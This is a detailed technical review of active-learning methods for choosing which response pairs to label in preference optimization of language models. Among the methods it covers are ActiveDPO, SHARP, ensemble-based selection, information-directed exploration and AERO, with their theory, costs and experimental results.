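The score also falls as labels accumulate in a pair's direction, even if annotators remain evenly split. In this sense it measures epistemic uncertainty.

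However, the score does not use the policy's predicted verdict. The gradient captures the direction of the change a label would cause, but the size also depends on how far the verdict departs from the policy's prediction. Lin and colleagues call the score forward-looking because, in their view, the gradient captures both. ActiveDPO gives a pair whose verdict the policy predicts with 95% probability the same score as an exact tie with the same gradient difference. Unlike the reward-gap score, it doesn't favour confident predictions, but it doesn't avoid them either, so some of its labels may only confirm what the policy already predicts.

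### What the theory proves

Proposition 1 of the ActiveDPO paper bounds the error in the reward gap. With $\hat\Delta$ for the estimated gap and $\Delta^*$ for the true one, it states that, with high probability, every possible pair satisfies

$$|\hat\Delta - \Delta^*| \;\le\; \nu \cdot s + \varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is the selection score up to a constant factor, $\nu$ is the same for all pairs, and $\varepsilon$ is a remainder that shrinks as the network gets wider. A low score guarantees a small error, apart from $\varepsilon$, but when the score is high the error may be large or small.

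The proof assumes Bradley-Terry verdicts, true rewards between −1 and 1, and a very wide, fully connected network as the reward model. It uses the theory of the *neural tangent kernel*. In a wide enough network, training changes each parameter so little that the gradients stay almost constant, and the network behaves like a linear model whose features are its initial gradients. A score designed for linear rewards can therefore be used here too. The remainder grows with the number of rounds and shrinks slowly with width, roughly as the width to the power of −1/6, so halving it takes a network about 64 times as wide.

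Language models are transformers, not fully connected networks. Lin and colleagues explain that their argument would need two results for transformers. Other researchers have proved the first, that the kernel stays constant during training. The second, that the trained model's predictions converge to those of a statistical model called a Gaussian process, has experimental support but no general proof. The theorem also requires an extra penalty in the loss for moving away from the starting parameters, whereas the experiments used the ordinary DPO loss and adjusted $\beta$ instead.

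The assumption of nearly constant gradients also fits awkwardly with the method, which recomputes them every round. A step in the proof shows that scores based on the current and initial gradients become the same as the width grows, so recomputing the gradients would make almost no difference in the setting the theorem covers. The theorem supports using the model's gradients, but the case for updating them as the policy changes has to come from experiments.

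The proposition also concerns reward gaps, not the quality of the policy's answers. Lin and colleagues argue that this distinction matters less with DPO, because the policy is the reward model and improving one directly improves the other. DPO does remove the risk that a good reward model trains a poor policy in a separate reinforcement learning stage. But accuracy on some pairs improves the policy more than accuracy on others, and the score does not distinguish an unfamiliar pair of poor answers from an unfamiliar pair of excellent ones.

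### Making the gradients affordable

A full gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters. The experiments used 3,000 responses per round, and the table shows how much storage their full gradients would need for a model with seven billion parameters, at four bytes per number.

| Kind of gradient | Numbers per response | Storage for 3,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 7 billion | 84 TB |
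| LoRA | 70 to 140 million | 0.8 to 1.7 TB |
| LoRA after projection | 8,192 | 0.1 GB |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it, so the gradient has only 1% to 2% as many numbers as the full model's gradient. The program then multiplies this gradient by a random matrix, which compresses it to 8,192 numbers. Such a projection approximately preserves the inner products between vectors (the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma), and the score depends on those. The projection also makes $V$ small enough to invert. Lin and colleagues found that smaller projections performed worse and larger ones performed no better.

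After ten rounds of 50 labels, $V$ covers at most 500 of the 8,192 directions. If $\lambda$ is small, the score mostly measures how much of a pair's gradient difference lies outside the directions already covered. A pair could therefore score highly because its topic is unusual or because a response is garbled.

Selecting in batches saves more computation, because the program trains the policy and recomputes the gradients only once per 50 labels. Adding each chosen pair to $V$ immediately keeps the batch from filling with near copies. The program can do this before the annotator responds, since $V$ contains no verdicts.

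Most of the remaining computation comes from running the model forwards and backwards to obtain the gradients. ActiveDPO generates 3,000 responses for 50 labels, or 60 per label, and computes a gradient for each response. Muldrew and colleagues' two-score method generated about 544 responses per label but needed no gradients for selection. Lin and colleagues consider the extra computation justified because human labels are usually much more expensive than computing. As with the reward gap, this holds only if the method saves enough labels.

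### Does the raw score favour short or long responses?

The size of a gradient depends on the length of the response, and Lin and colleagues give two opposite accounts of the resulting bias. One is that longer texts have smaller gradients, so the raw score favours short responses, although people often want fuller answers to questions. The other is that longer responses have larger gradients, so the raw score favours long responses whether or not they are better.

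Each account may be right about a different kind of gradient, one summed over tokens and the other averaged. Suppose every token contributes a gradient of length 1, and these gradients are all at right angles to one another. Their sum has length 10 for a response of 100 tokens and 20 for one of 400, while their average has length 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a bias towards long responses seems more likely in ActiveDPO. Lin and colleagues take the claim about short responses from earlier work on selecting fine-tuning data, where losses are commonly averaged over tokens.

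In either case, the program fixes this by scaling every gradient to length 1 before computing the score. If it scales them before subtracting, the length of the difference depends only on the angle between the two gradients. That length is 0 when they point the same way and about 1.41 when they are at right angles, so pairs of nearly identical responses still score close to zero.

In a test with Gemma-2B on long-form questions, normalisation consistently improved the results. It had little effect on Reddit summaries, which Lin and colleagues attribute to their more uniform length. The test supports normalising the gradients, but it does not show whether selection without normalisation favours longer or shorter responses. Comparing the lengths of the responses chosen with and without normalisation would show this.

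### What the ActiveDPO experiments found

Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarising Reddit posts and on WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers. In each round, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 random prompts. The responses formed 3,000 pairs, from which each selector chose 50 for labelling. A reward model labelled the chosen pairs and also scored the trained policies' answers to 100 prompts. The average of those scores was the main measure.

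By this measure, ActiveDPO consistently did better than random selection, APO, and the method of Muldrew and colleagues. Its win rate against the starting model was generally the highest in the last few rounds. The method of Muldrew and colleagues worked well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B, where it started well and then fell behind. One would expect this if more of its large reward gaps became correct as training went on.

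According to a footnote, the APO baseline did not generate new responses as the policy improved, while ActiveDPO did. Part of ActiveDPO's advantage over APO may therefore come from newer responses, even though the main text says that the selectors differed only in how they chose pairs. The comparison with random selection is better evidence about the gradient score.

In another footnote, Lin and colleagues say that the selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models and on very noisy datasets. They use this to explain why ActiveDPO ended up performing about as well as other methods on Reddit summaries with Llama-2-7B, the largest model they tested. The trend matters because developers have the most to gain from saving labels on models far larger than this. It also fits Oh and colleagues' finding that random selection is hard to beat with modern models, though that study tested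 selection by entropy and the reward gap, not by gradients.

### When the same model labels and grades

Lin and colleagues use a reward model as a simulated annotator, and say it can stand in for people because it learned from human preferences. They used two public DeBERTa-based models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. OpenAssistant's *reward model deberta v3 large v2* page reports their accuracy on held-out human comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The model for Reddit summaries matched the human choice 72.23% of the time, and the model for WebGPT only 61.57%. People also disagree with one another, so 100% isn't achievable, but the WebGPT model still differed from the recorded human choice in more than a third of cases.

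The same reward model labelled the policy's training comparisons and graded its answers. If the reward model favours something that people do not, such as a certain phrase, a policy that learns to produce it gets a higher grade. A selector that quickly exposes such biases would therefore look good in this experiment even if people liked the resulting policy no better. Oh and colleagues found that some policies trained on a weak DeBERTa annotator's labels lost general ability while their win rates rose.

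The comparison between selectors is still fair in one respect, because they all used the same annotator and grader. It shows that ActiveDPO learned this simulated annotator's preferences from fewer labels. To show that it would save human labels, researchers would need a different grader, preferably people, and ideally human labels too.

### D-optimal design and the last layer of the policy

ActiveDPO's way of picking pairs is closely related to an older method from the statistics of experiments. A *D-optimal design* chooses the measurements that maximise the determinant of a matrix like $V$. The larger the determinant, the smaller the region of parameter values that remain plausible after the measurements. Adding one pair multiplies the determinant by one plus its squared score:

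$$\det(V + \varphi\varphi^\top) = \det(V)\,\big(1 + \varphi^\top V^{-1}\varphi\big)$$

In the three-pair example, the determinant starts at 1 and would become 2 if we added $a$, 1.89 if we added $b$ or 1.81 if we added $c$. Choosing the highest-scoring pair at each step is therefore the greedy way to build a D-optimal design.

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the idea to DPO with a simpler model of the policy. They assume that only the last layer changes during training, so that the probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\phi(x,y)^\top\theta}$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of numbers in the language model's last hidden layer and $\theta$ is the set of weights being trained. Under this assumption, the gradient difference of a pair is $\beta$ times the difference between its two lists. Computing the lists takes only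 a forward pass, without the backward pass that ActiveDPO needs.

They also include the policy's predicted verdict. If $z$ is the difference between a pair's two lists and $p$ is the predicted chance that the first response wins, the matrix is

$$H = \gamma I + \beta^2 \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^\top$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant. The factor $p(1-p)$ comes from the curvature of the DPO loss. It is 0.25 for an exact tie and 0.0475 for a prediction of 95%, because an annotator's answer to a question that is nearly settled carries little information.

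To see the effect, give the three pairs from before some predictions, use $a$, $b$ and $c$ as the feature differences, and set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 1:

| Pair | Predicted chance | $p(1-p)$ | Squared ActiveDPO score | Squared score with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 95% | 0.048 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| $b$ | 60% | 0.240 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| $c$ | 52% | 0.250 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

With a budget of two labels, ActiveDPO chooses $a$ and then $c$. With the predictions included, the program chooses $b$ and then $c$, because the policy is already confident about $a$. That is the better choice if the policy is right about $a$, but not if it is wrong.

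Kveton and colleagues prove that the largest error in any predicted reward gap shrinks roughly as $d/\sqrt{n}$, with $d$ features and $n$ labels. Their language-model experiments had 4,096 features, so $d/\sqrt{n}$ falls below 1 only after about 17 million labels, ignoring constants. The theorem's assumptions already keep the error below 2, so the bound gives the rate at which the error shrinks but guarantees almost nothing at realistic budgets. The proof also requires a sufficiently diverse pool, and they do not bound the constant that measures this diversity.

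The method is called ADPO, a name it shares with the pseudo-labelling method of Ji and colleagues. A variant, ADPO+, is a filter that uses every label in the pool to pick a subset to train on.

In tests on image features, where the assumption about the last layer holds exactly, ADPO+ reached the same maximum error with fewer than 8,192 examples as random choice did with 32,768. ADPO came second on this measure. Kveton and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3 on 5,000 prompts from the chat dataset Nectar, with two existing responses each. ADPO+ was clearly best on the DPO loss and on the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses. ADPO, the version that would save labels, did less well, though it was among the best three of five methods at larger budgets. The accuracy results were the least clear, which Kveton and colleagues attribute to many pairs containing responses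 of similar quality. All three measures test how well the policy ranks existing responses, so the experiment does not show whether it wrote better ones.

### A score based on both possible verdicts

In *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate the size of the DPO update that each possible verdict on a pair would cause. They score the pair by dividing the average size by the standard deviation, as the Sharpe ratio in finance divides an investment's expected return by its risk. They don't use the average alone because it can be high for a pair that teaches little, such as a sensible response and a gibberish one. An annotator is unlikely to prefer the gibberish, but that verdict would cause a very large update, which raises the average.

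The two possible updates have a simple form. If $p$ is the predicted chance that the first response wins, the update has length $(1-p)\|\varphi\|$ when the annotator picks that response and $p\|\varphi\|$ when the annotator picks the other. One version of the method, SHARP, treats the two verdicts as equally likely. The average is then $\|\varphi\|/2$ and the standard deviation is $|2p-1|\,\|\varphi\|/2$. The other version, W-SHARP, weights the verdicts by the policy's own prediction. Dividing gives

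$$\text{SHARP} = \frac{1}{|2p-1|}, \qquad \text{W-SHARP} = \frac{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{|2p-1|}$$

The gradient has cancelled out. Belakaria and colleagues present this as a computational advantage, since the program no longer has to compute gradients to choose pairs. But it also means that the score contains no information about which parameters a label would change or which directions earlier labels have covered. Only the predicted chance remains, and both versions rise as it approaches one half:

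| Pair | Predicted chance | SHARP | W-SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 95% | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| $b$ | 60% | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| $c$ | 52% | 25.00 | 24.98 |

Both versions therefore rank pairs from the smallest reward gap to the largest, the reverse of the order that Muldrew and colleagues use. Belakaria and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly and suggested that a prior prediction may not be necessary in this setting. A simpler explanation follows from the formulas, since both versions choose the same pairs when given the same policy and pool.

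The cancellation also removes the protection against gibberish. Before preference training, the predicted chance that one answer is preferred over the other is 50% for every pair, so a sensible answer paired with gibberish gets the same top score as any other pair. That pair keeps a high score until training moves the implicit rewards of its two answers apart.

The experiments used GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and on a set of Reddit answers. At each step, the program scored 384 existing pairs and used the labels of the top 64. GPT-4o compared the policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, judging each pair in both orders. Belakaria and colleagues report that both versions consistently beat ordinary DPO with the same number of labels, by up to 5% in win rate.

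Since the score reduces to the reward gap, this result is evidence for labelling near ties. It conflicts with Ji and colleagues' finding that their method did no better than the usual order when it trained only on near ties without pseudo-labels. The two studies used different datasets, models and measures, so neither result is conclusive. Belakaria and colleagues also caution that choosing only high-scoring pairs may make the training data unrepresentative.

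### Combining novelty with near ties

Zhao and Jun, who object to designs that use only the width of a confidence interval, turn the objection into a practical score:

$$\text{half the width of the interval} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

Of the two intervals compared earlier, the one from 1 to 5 scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the one from −0.3 to 0.5 scores 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The first term is half the interval's width, which plays the same role as ActiveDPO's score because it shrinks as similar pairs are labelled. Subtracting the second term, the midpoint's distance from zero, favours near ties.

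Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can save many labels in a deliberately simple case. Suppose there are $d$ pairs, and labelling one gives no information about the others. All but one have a true reward gap of 1, and the last has a much smaller gap of $\epsilon$. A rule based on width spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs, for a total of about $d/\epsilon^2$. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling a pair once its order is clear and needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. This saving requires many labels for the same pair, which with people would mean asking several annotators the same question.

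Their more elaborate algorithm, which has the near-optimal bound, is unusual in that it requires all the chosen pairs to be labelled a second time at the end. This is because its confidence intervals are valid only if earlier labels did not influence which pairs were chosen.

In their main experiment, Zhao and Jun used recorded human preferences from Anthropic's dataset. They kept a small Gemma 2 model frozen and trained only a linear reward on top of it, in batches of 50 labels over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early on but then improved little. Choosing only the smallest estimated gaps started slowly and caught up later. The combined score did better than both. Zhao and Jun say D-optimal design stalled because it does not use the labels it collects. But their formula for it includes the current predictions, as Kveton and colleagues' does, so this can't be the whole explanation.

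In a synthetic test, a rule based only on near ties did poorly. The pool had 60 easy pairs pointing in many directions and 40 hard pairs that differed very little from one another. Choosing the smallest estimated gaps concentrated the labels on the hard pairs and left the reward uncertain in most other directions. After 20,000 labels, this method had confidently ordered far fewer pairs than the others. The same could happen with SHARP, which also has no term for coverage.

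Zhao and Jun also checked whether the reward models could pick good answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and two larger reward models graded the selections. The combined score did better on average than all five alternatives at three labelling budgets, but its lead over D-optimal design was smaller than its lead over some others, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Unlike in the ActiveDPO experiments, the labels came from people and separate models did the grading. But Zhao and Jun did not train a language model, and they leave open how much a better reward model would improve one.

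A team could apply the same idea to a policy by multiplying ActiveDPO's score by a constant and subtracting the size of the implicit reward gap. The constant can change which pair is chosen first. The example pairs $a$, $b$ and $c$ have scores of 1, 0.94 and 0.9 before squaring, and their predicted chances correspond to gaps of 2.94, 0.41 and 0.08. With a constant of 1, the first choice is $c$, the nearest tie. With a constant of 10 it is $b$, and with 100 it is $a$, as in ActiveDPO. The team would have to tune the constant, and every trial with a new annotator would use some of the labels the method is meant to save.

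## Keeping a separate model of reward uncertainty

ActiveDPO and similar methods estimate uncertainty from the policy. In an alternative design, the policy generates the responses, and a separate reward model that estimates its own uncertainty selects the pair for the annotator to label. This requires training a second model, but the policy can then be trained on different pairs from those the annotator labels.

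### What disagreement between reward models measures

Such an estimate usually comes from an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained on the same labels but from different random initial weights. When few labels are relevant to a comparison, each model's prediction still depends mostly on its initial weights, so the predictions differ. More relevant labels would bring the predictions into agreement, which is why their spread measures epistemic uncertainty.

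A single reward score cannot do this, since a predicted chance of 50% can come from too few labels or from evenly split annotators. Suppose an ensemble of four predicts the chance that the first response wins in two pairs:

| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 50% | 48% | 52% | 50% | 0.0002 |
| Q | 10% | 90% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0.125 |

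Treat the members as four equally plausible theories of what annotators like, and suppose the annotator picks the first response. Bayes' rule then gives each theory a weight in proportion to the chance it had assigned to that verdict. The average prediction for Q rises from 50% to 75%, while the one for P rises to only 50.04%. In general, an average of $m$ becomes

$$m + \frac{\text{variance}}{m}$$

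so the variance shows how far a label would move the prediction.

Entropy gives a similar result. The average prediction is an even chance for both pairs, so its entropy is 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes. The members' own predictions have an average entropy of 0.693 for P but only 0.413 for Q. Subtracting this average from the entropy of the average prediction gives the epistemic part, which is 0.28 for Q and almost nothing for P. The rest is uncertainty that, under each member's predictions, would remain however many labels were collected.

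Training many full-sized reward models would take a lot of compute, so the ensemble's members usually share one language model and differ only in the small networks on top, called heads. An extra term in the loss pulls each head towards its own random starting weights, which stops the heads from all making the same predictions. As with dropout, members that share most of their weights can also share mistakes, so they may agree on a wrong prediction.

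### Which uncertain pair deserves the label

As in the router example, the most uncertain pair is not always the most useful one. Suppose three members give these rewards to four responses:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| C | −3.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| D | −1.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |

The members' predictions differ most for C against D, where the variance of the predicted chance is 0.13, compared with 0.04 for A against B. But every member ranks C and D below A and B, so a label on C and D would not help find the best response. *Double Thompson sampling* avoids such pairs by drawing a member at random and taking the response it ranks highest, then drawing again until a member ranks a different response highest. Here it can only choose A and B.

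In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) compared the two rules using a simulated annotator. Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the policy never changed. The finished system wrote many responses and returned the one with the highest estimated reward. Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer labels than random pairs to reach a high win rate. It also did better than choosing the most uncertain pair, and better than the best rule they found that used a single reward score.

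*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added a policy that learns alongside the ensemble. Its method, SEA, takes the response that a randomly drawn ensemble member scores highest and pairs it with the response whose chance of beating it is most uncertain. In the example, this again gives A and B. The policy trains on the annotator's verdicts and on extra pairs labelled by randomly drawn members.

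They tested SEA on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model as the annotator. SEA needed between a half and a fifth as many labels as online DPO with ordinary on-policy pairs. Muldrew and colleagues' reward-gap method also saved many labels at one billion parameters, but at 6.9 billion it did about the same as ordinary pairs. Oh and colleagues later found something similar with newer models.

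Liu and colleagues also tested SEA's components separately at the smallest scale. Choosing pairs with the ensemble worked better than ordinary sampling, and adding the ensemble's labels improved the policy further. A version with a fixed policy stopped improving once the ensemble had converged, because it could only choose among responses from the original model.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, SEA's rule trained the best policy, followed by choosing the most uncertain pair, then double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues had found that double Thompson sampling did better than choosing the most uncertain pair. The difference probably comes from how each system uses the labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues used them to pick the best of many responses, which depends on ranking the top candidates correctly, and double Thompson sampling is good at that. Liu and colleagues trained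 the policy directly on the labelled pairs, and a policy trained this way gets only a weak update from two responses of similar quality. Double Thompson sampling still suits a live chat service, where users have to read both responses, because Liu and colleagues found that it showed the best responses during training.

### Efficient exploration with 200,000 labels

Google DeepMind researchers then tested the design on a much larger scale. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 varied prompts. They compared four ways of collecting labels:

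| Scheme | Who writes the responses | When the models train | Which pair gets the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once all the labels are in | A random pair |
| Periodic | The latest policy, which changes every 25,600 labels | From the beginning again after every 25,600 labels | A random pair |
| Online | The current policy | After every 64 labels | A random two of 16 responses |
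| Information-directed | The current policy | After every 64 labels | The two of 16 responses with the greatest variance |

One round of the information-directed scheme works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 members predicts the verdict on every pair, and the program picks the pair whose predicted chance varies most between members.
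3. The annotator judges the 64 chosen pairs.
4. The program updates the main reward model on the verdicts, then updates each member of the ensemble.
5. The policy trains on the same 64 prompts, using the labelled pair and the pair with the highest and lowest estimated rewards.
6. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts and trains on the pairs with the widest gaps in estimated reward, without any new labels.

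Each member of the ensemble contains a small, fixed random network and a trained one. The trained network learns to compensate for the random one only on familiar responses, so the random networks cause the members to disagree on unfamiliar responses. Together, the networks add less than 5% to the model's parameters.

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Labelling the first pair could only show which wording the annotator prefers, while labelling the second shows which answer is right.

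The policy learns from the reward model's predictions, not directly from the annotator's verdicts. If $p$ is the predicted chance that a response beats the other one in its pair, the update changes the response's log probability in proportion to

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge". A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions. With $p$ at 0.7 and no nudge, the two responses in a pair get signals of +0.20 and −0.20. A nudge of 0.02, to take an illustrative value, makes them +0.22 and −0.18.

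Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but produced worse policies than the nudge did. This may be because lowering one response's probability raises the probability of others without controlling which ones, and some of those may be nonsense. The nudge shifts the balance slightly towards raising the probability of text the policy has just written.

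#### The measured gain and the projected one

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed policy matched the win rate of an offline policy trained on 200,000. This gain of more than ten times is a measurement. The abstract also mentions a gain of 1,000 times, which is an extrapolation: a million labels would match a billion offline ones. To get it, Asghari and colleagues fitted each scheme's win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

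$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

and extended both curves. The offline curve has to extend from 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times beyond the data. The formula also assumes that both schemes would eventually win every comparison.

The estimated gain at a million labels is very sensitive to the fitted exponents. Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ information-directed labels grows as $n^{k}$, where $k$ is the ratio of the information-directed exponent to the offline one. Gains of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million imply that $k$ is about 2.2. If the gain at 20,000 labels stayed at 10, a $k$ of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230 at a million, and a $k$ of 2.5 would give about 3,500. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the gain grows with the number of labels than it is for any particular gain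 at a million.

The tenfold gain also reflects several changes at once. The offline and information-directed schemes differ in where the responses come from, how often the models train, whether the policy gets the nudge and how the program picks pairs. Asghari and colleagues credit both online learning and selection with enormous gains. Only the comparison between the online and information-directed schemes isolates the effect of selection, although those two also differ in the extra heads. SEA's saving is better evidence of what selection alone contributes, because its baseline also trained online, but part of that saving came from the ensemble's labels.

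If human labels arrived weekly, the benefit of online training would probably be reduced, since 20,000 labels in batches of 64 take more than 300 rounds. The periodic scheme is closer to how teams buy human labels, and it works exactly like the offline scheme for its first 25,600 labels.

A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the annotator. It was trained on real human judgements, and the program sampled each label from the model's predicted probabilities, so the labels contained some noise. But the same model was also used to evaluate the final policies.

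#### What happened without a reward model

Asghari and colleagues also tried training the policy directly on the verdicts, with no reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than the offline scheme but was not competitive with the online scheme, even though that scheme picked its pairs at random. They cite ActiveDPO among the earlier work that had made direct training look promising.

This result counts against how ActiveDPO trains more than how it selects comparisons. After learning from a label, a reward model can score any number of new responses, and in this system the policy trains on twice as many prompts as the annotator sees. DPO uses each label only for the pair it belongs to. But Asghari and colleagues do not report testing ActiveDPO's gradient score, and ActiveDPO's experiments used hundreds of labels, not tens of thousands. A team could also use gradients to choose which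 comparisons to label for a separate reward model.

### Buying labels only where the ensemble disagrees

If the ensemble already agrees on the best response to a prompt, the team may not need the annotator at all. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) use this idea to divide prompts between the annotator and the ensemble. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each of 20 heads votes for its favourite. If $p_j$ is the share of votes for response $j$, the disagreement is

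$$-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

A unanimous vote scores 0, a split of 17 to 3 scores 0.42, and a split of 10, 5 and 5 scores 1.04. In a typical batch, the median score was 0.41, and votes were unanimous on at least a tenth of the prompts. Otsu's method, a rule from image processing, then divides each batch into high-scoring and low-scoring groups at the point that best separates their averages.

The program sends high-disagreement prompts to the annotator, using SEA's rule to choose the pairs. For the other prompts, it takes the pair on which the ensemble's average prediction is most confident and uses that prediction as the label. It also drops pairs if the average entropy of the members' individual predictions is above 0.6, which is the entropy of a 71% prediction. In the earlier example, this filter would remove P and keep Q.

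The ensemble's labels train the policy but never the ensemble itself, because its own guesses are not new evidence. The annotator labels every prompt during the first eight rounds, so the ensemble has 1,024 labels from the annotator before its own labels are used.

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with SEA and online DPO, using a reward model as the annotator. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers, with the number of annotator labels in brackets. The ranges are standard errors over three runs, and scores without a range come from a single run.

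| Policy | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1 | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 ± 0.2 (45,300) | 15.3 ± 0.4 (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1 | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 ± 0.5 (45,300) | 11.7 ± 0.4 (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7 | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and did at least as well. The evidence is less clear on Arena-Hard, where the eight-billion-parameter policy's style-corrected score was 17.0 before any preference training and 17.2 after AERO.

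Most of the saving in labels came from choosing which prompts to send to the annotator. When Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts but picked them at random, the policy did worse at every label count they compared, averaged over three runs. Removing the entropy filter made little difference. Labelling each pair with a single head, as SEA does, worked somewhat worse later in training than using the ensemble's average. Also sending low-confidence pairs to the annotator used about 38,000 labels and brought no improvement.

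The automatic threshold seems to buy more labels than necessary. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B when a fixed share of prompts went to the annotator instead, with one run for each fixed share:

| Share sent to the annotator | Labels | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| Automatic, about 46% | 26,900 to 27,600 | 63.8% to 64.6% |
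| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

The number of labels hardly mattered across an almost fourfold range. Perhaps selecting by disagreement picks out the few prompts that matter, or perhaps this task needs few labels however the program picks them. Sending a random 15% to the annotator would help distinguish these explanations.

The extra computation is cheap compared with human labels. Over three runs with Llama-3.2-1B, AERO used about 160 GPU-hours and 81,800 labels, while online DPO used about 67 GPU-hours and 192,000 labels. At $2 per GPU-hour, AERO's extra computation costs roughly 0.17 cents per label saved.

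Agreement within the ensemble did not reliably predict the annotator's choice. In an audit of 6,381 ensemble labels, the annotator agreed with 76.4%, even though these labels were for the pairs on which the ensemble was most confident. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong at random, each label is worth $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a correct one. At AERO's error rate of 23.6%, that is 0.28, so the 99,700 ensemble labels in the three runs would have been worth about 28,000 correct ones. The true value is probably lower, because mistakes that the heads share do not average out.

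CoAct, a method by Xu and colleagues, divides the labelling in a similar way but without a separate reward model. The policy answers each question eight times, and the program pairs a response that gives the most common final answer with one that gives the least common. Pairs from questions with little agreement go to the annotator. The policy labels most of the others itself, on the assumption that the most common answer is right.

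A policy can also make the same mistake eight times, so CoAct sends the annotator some questions on which the policy's answers mostly agree. It chooses those that the policy represents as least similar to questions the policy has answered correctly. On grade-school maths, the policy's preferred answer was wrong in 83% of the pairs selected this way.

With 300 annotator labels in each of four rounds, CoAct raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on these problems from 23.5% to 43.6%, while the best method from Muldrew and colleagues reached 39.4%. Without self-labelled pairs or the new practice questions that CoAct also generates, accuracy was 36.4%. On harder competition problems, where the starting model was right less than 5% of the time, CoAct did worse than all the alternatives after the first round but was ahead by the third. Xu and colleagues attribute the slow start to unreliable self-labels.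 The model also trains on these labels, which it produced itself, a risk that AERO reduces by keeping the ensemble separate. Counting matching answers only works for questions with a definite answer.

### Pairs that inform a reward model and pairs that train a policy

A pair that is very useful for training a reward model may still be a poor training example for a policy. Melikidze and colleagues show this most clearly in ActiveUltraFeedback, where they tested each way of choosing pairs by training a reward model on the labelled pairs and, separately, training a policy on them with DPO.

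The policy, an eight-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 family, trains on the data but has no part in choosing it. Thirty other open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each write one response to every prompt. An ensemble of 20 heads on a separate reward model picks two of the 30 responses, and a large Qwen model annotates responses by scoring them from 1 to 5.

Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules for choosing pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. DRTS pairs the best response under one random draw from the ensemble's range of plausible rewards with the worst response under another. DeltaUCB chooses the pair in which one response would have the highest chance of beating the other under the most favourable plausible rewards. Both rules follow other researchers' earlier "delta learning hypothesis" that the difference in quality between two responses matters more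 for training than how good either one is.

The table shows average quality scores for the preferred and rejected responses, followed by the gains from training, in points out of 100. InfoMax picks the most uncertain pair. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a large Qwen model with one from a tiny Qwen model and assumes the large model's response is better, so it needs no annotator.

| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Reward model's gain | Policy's gain |
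|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 10.0 | 13.7 |

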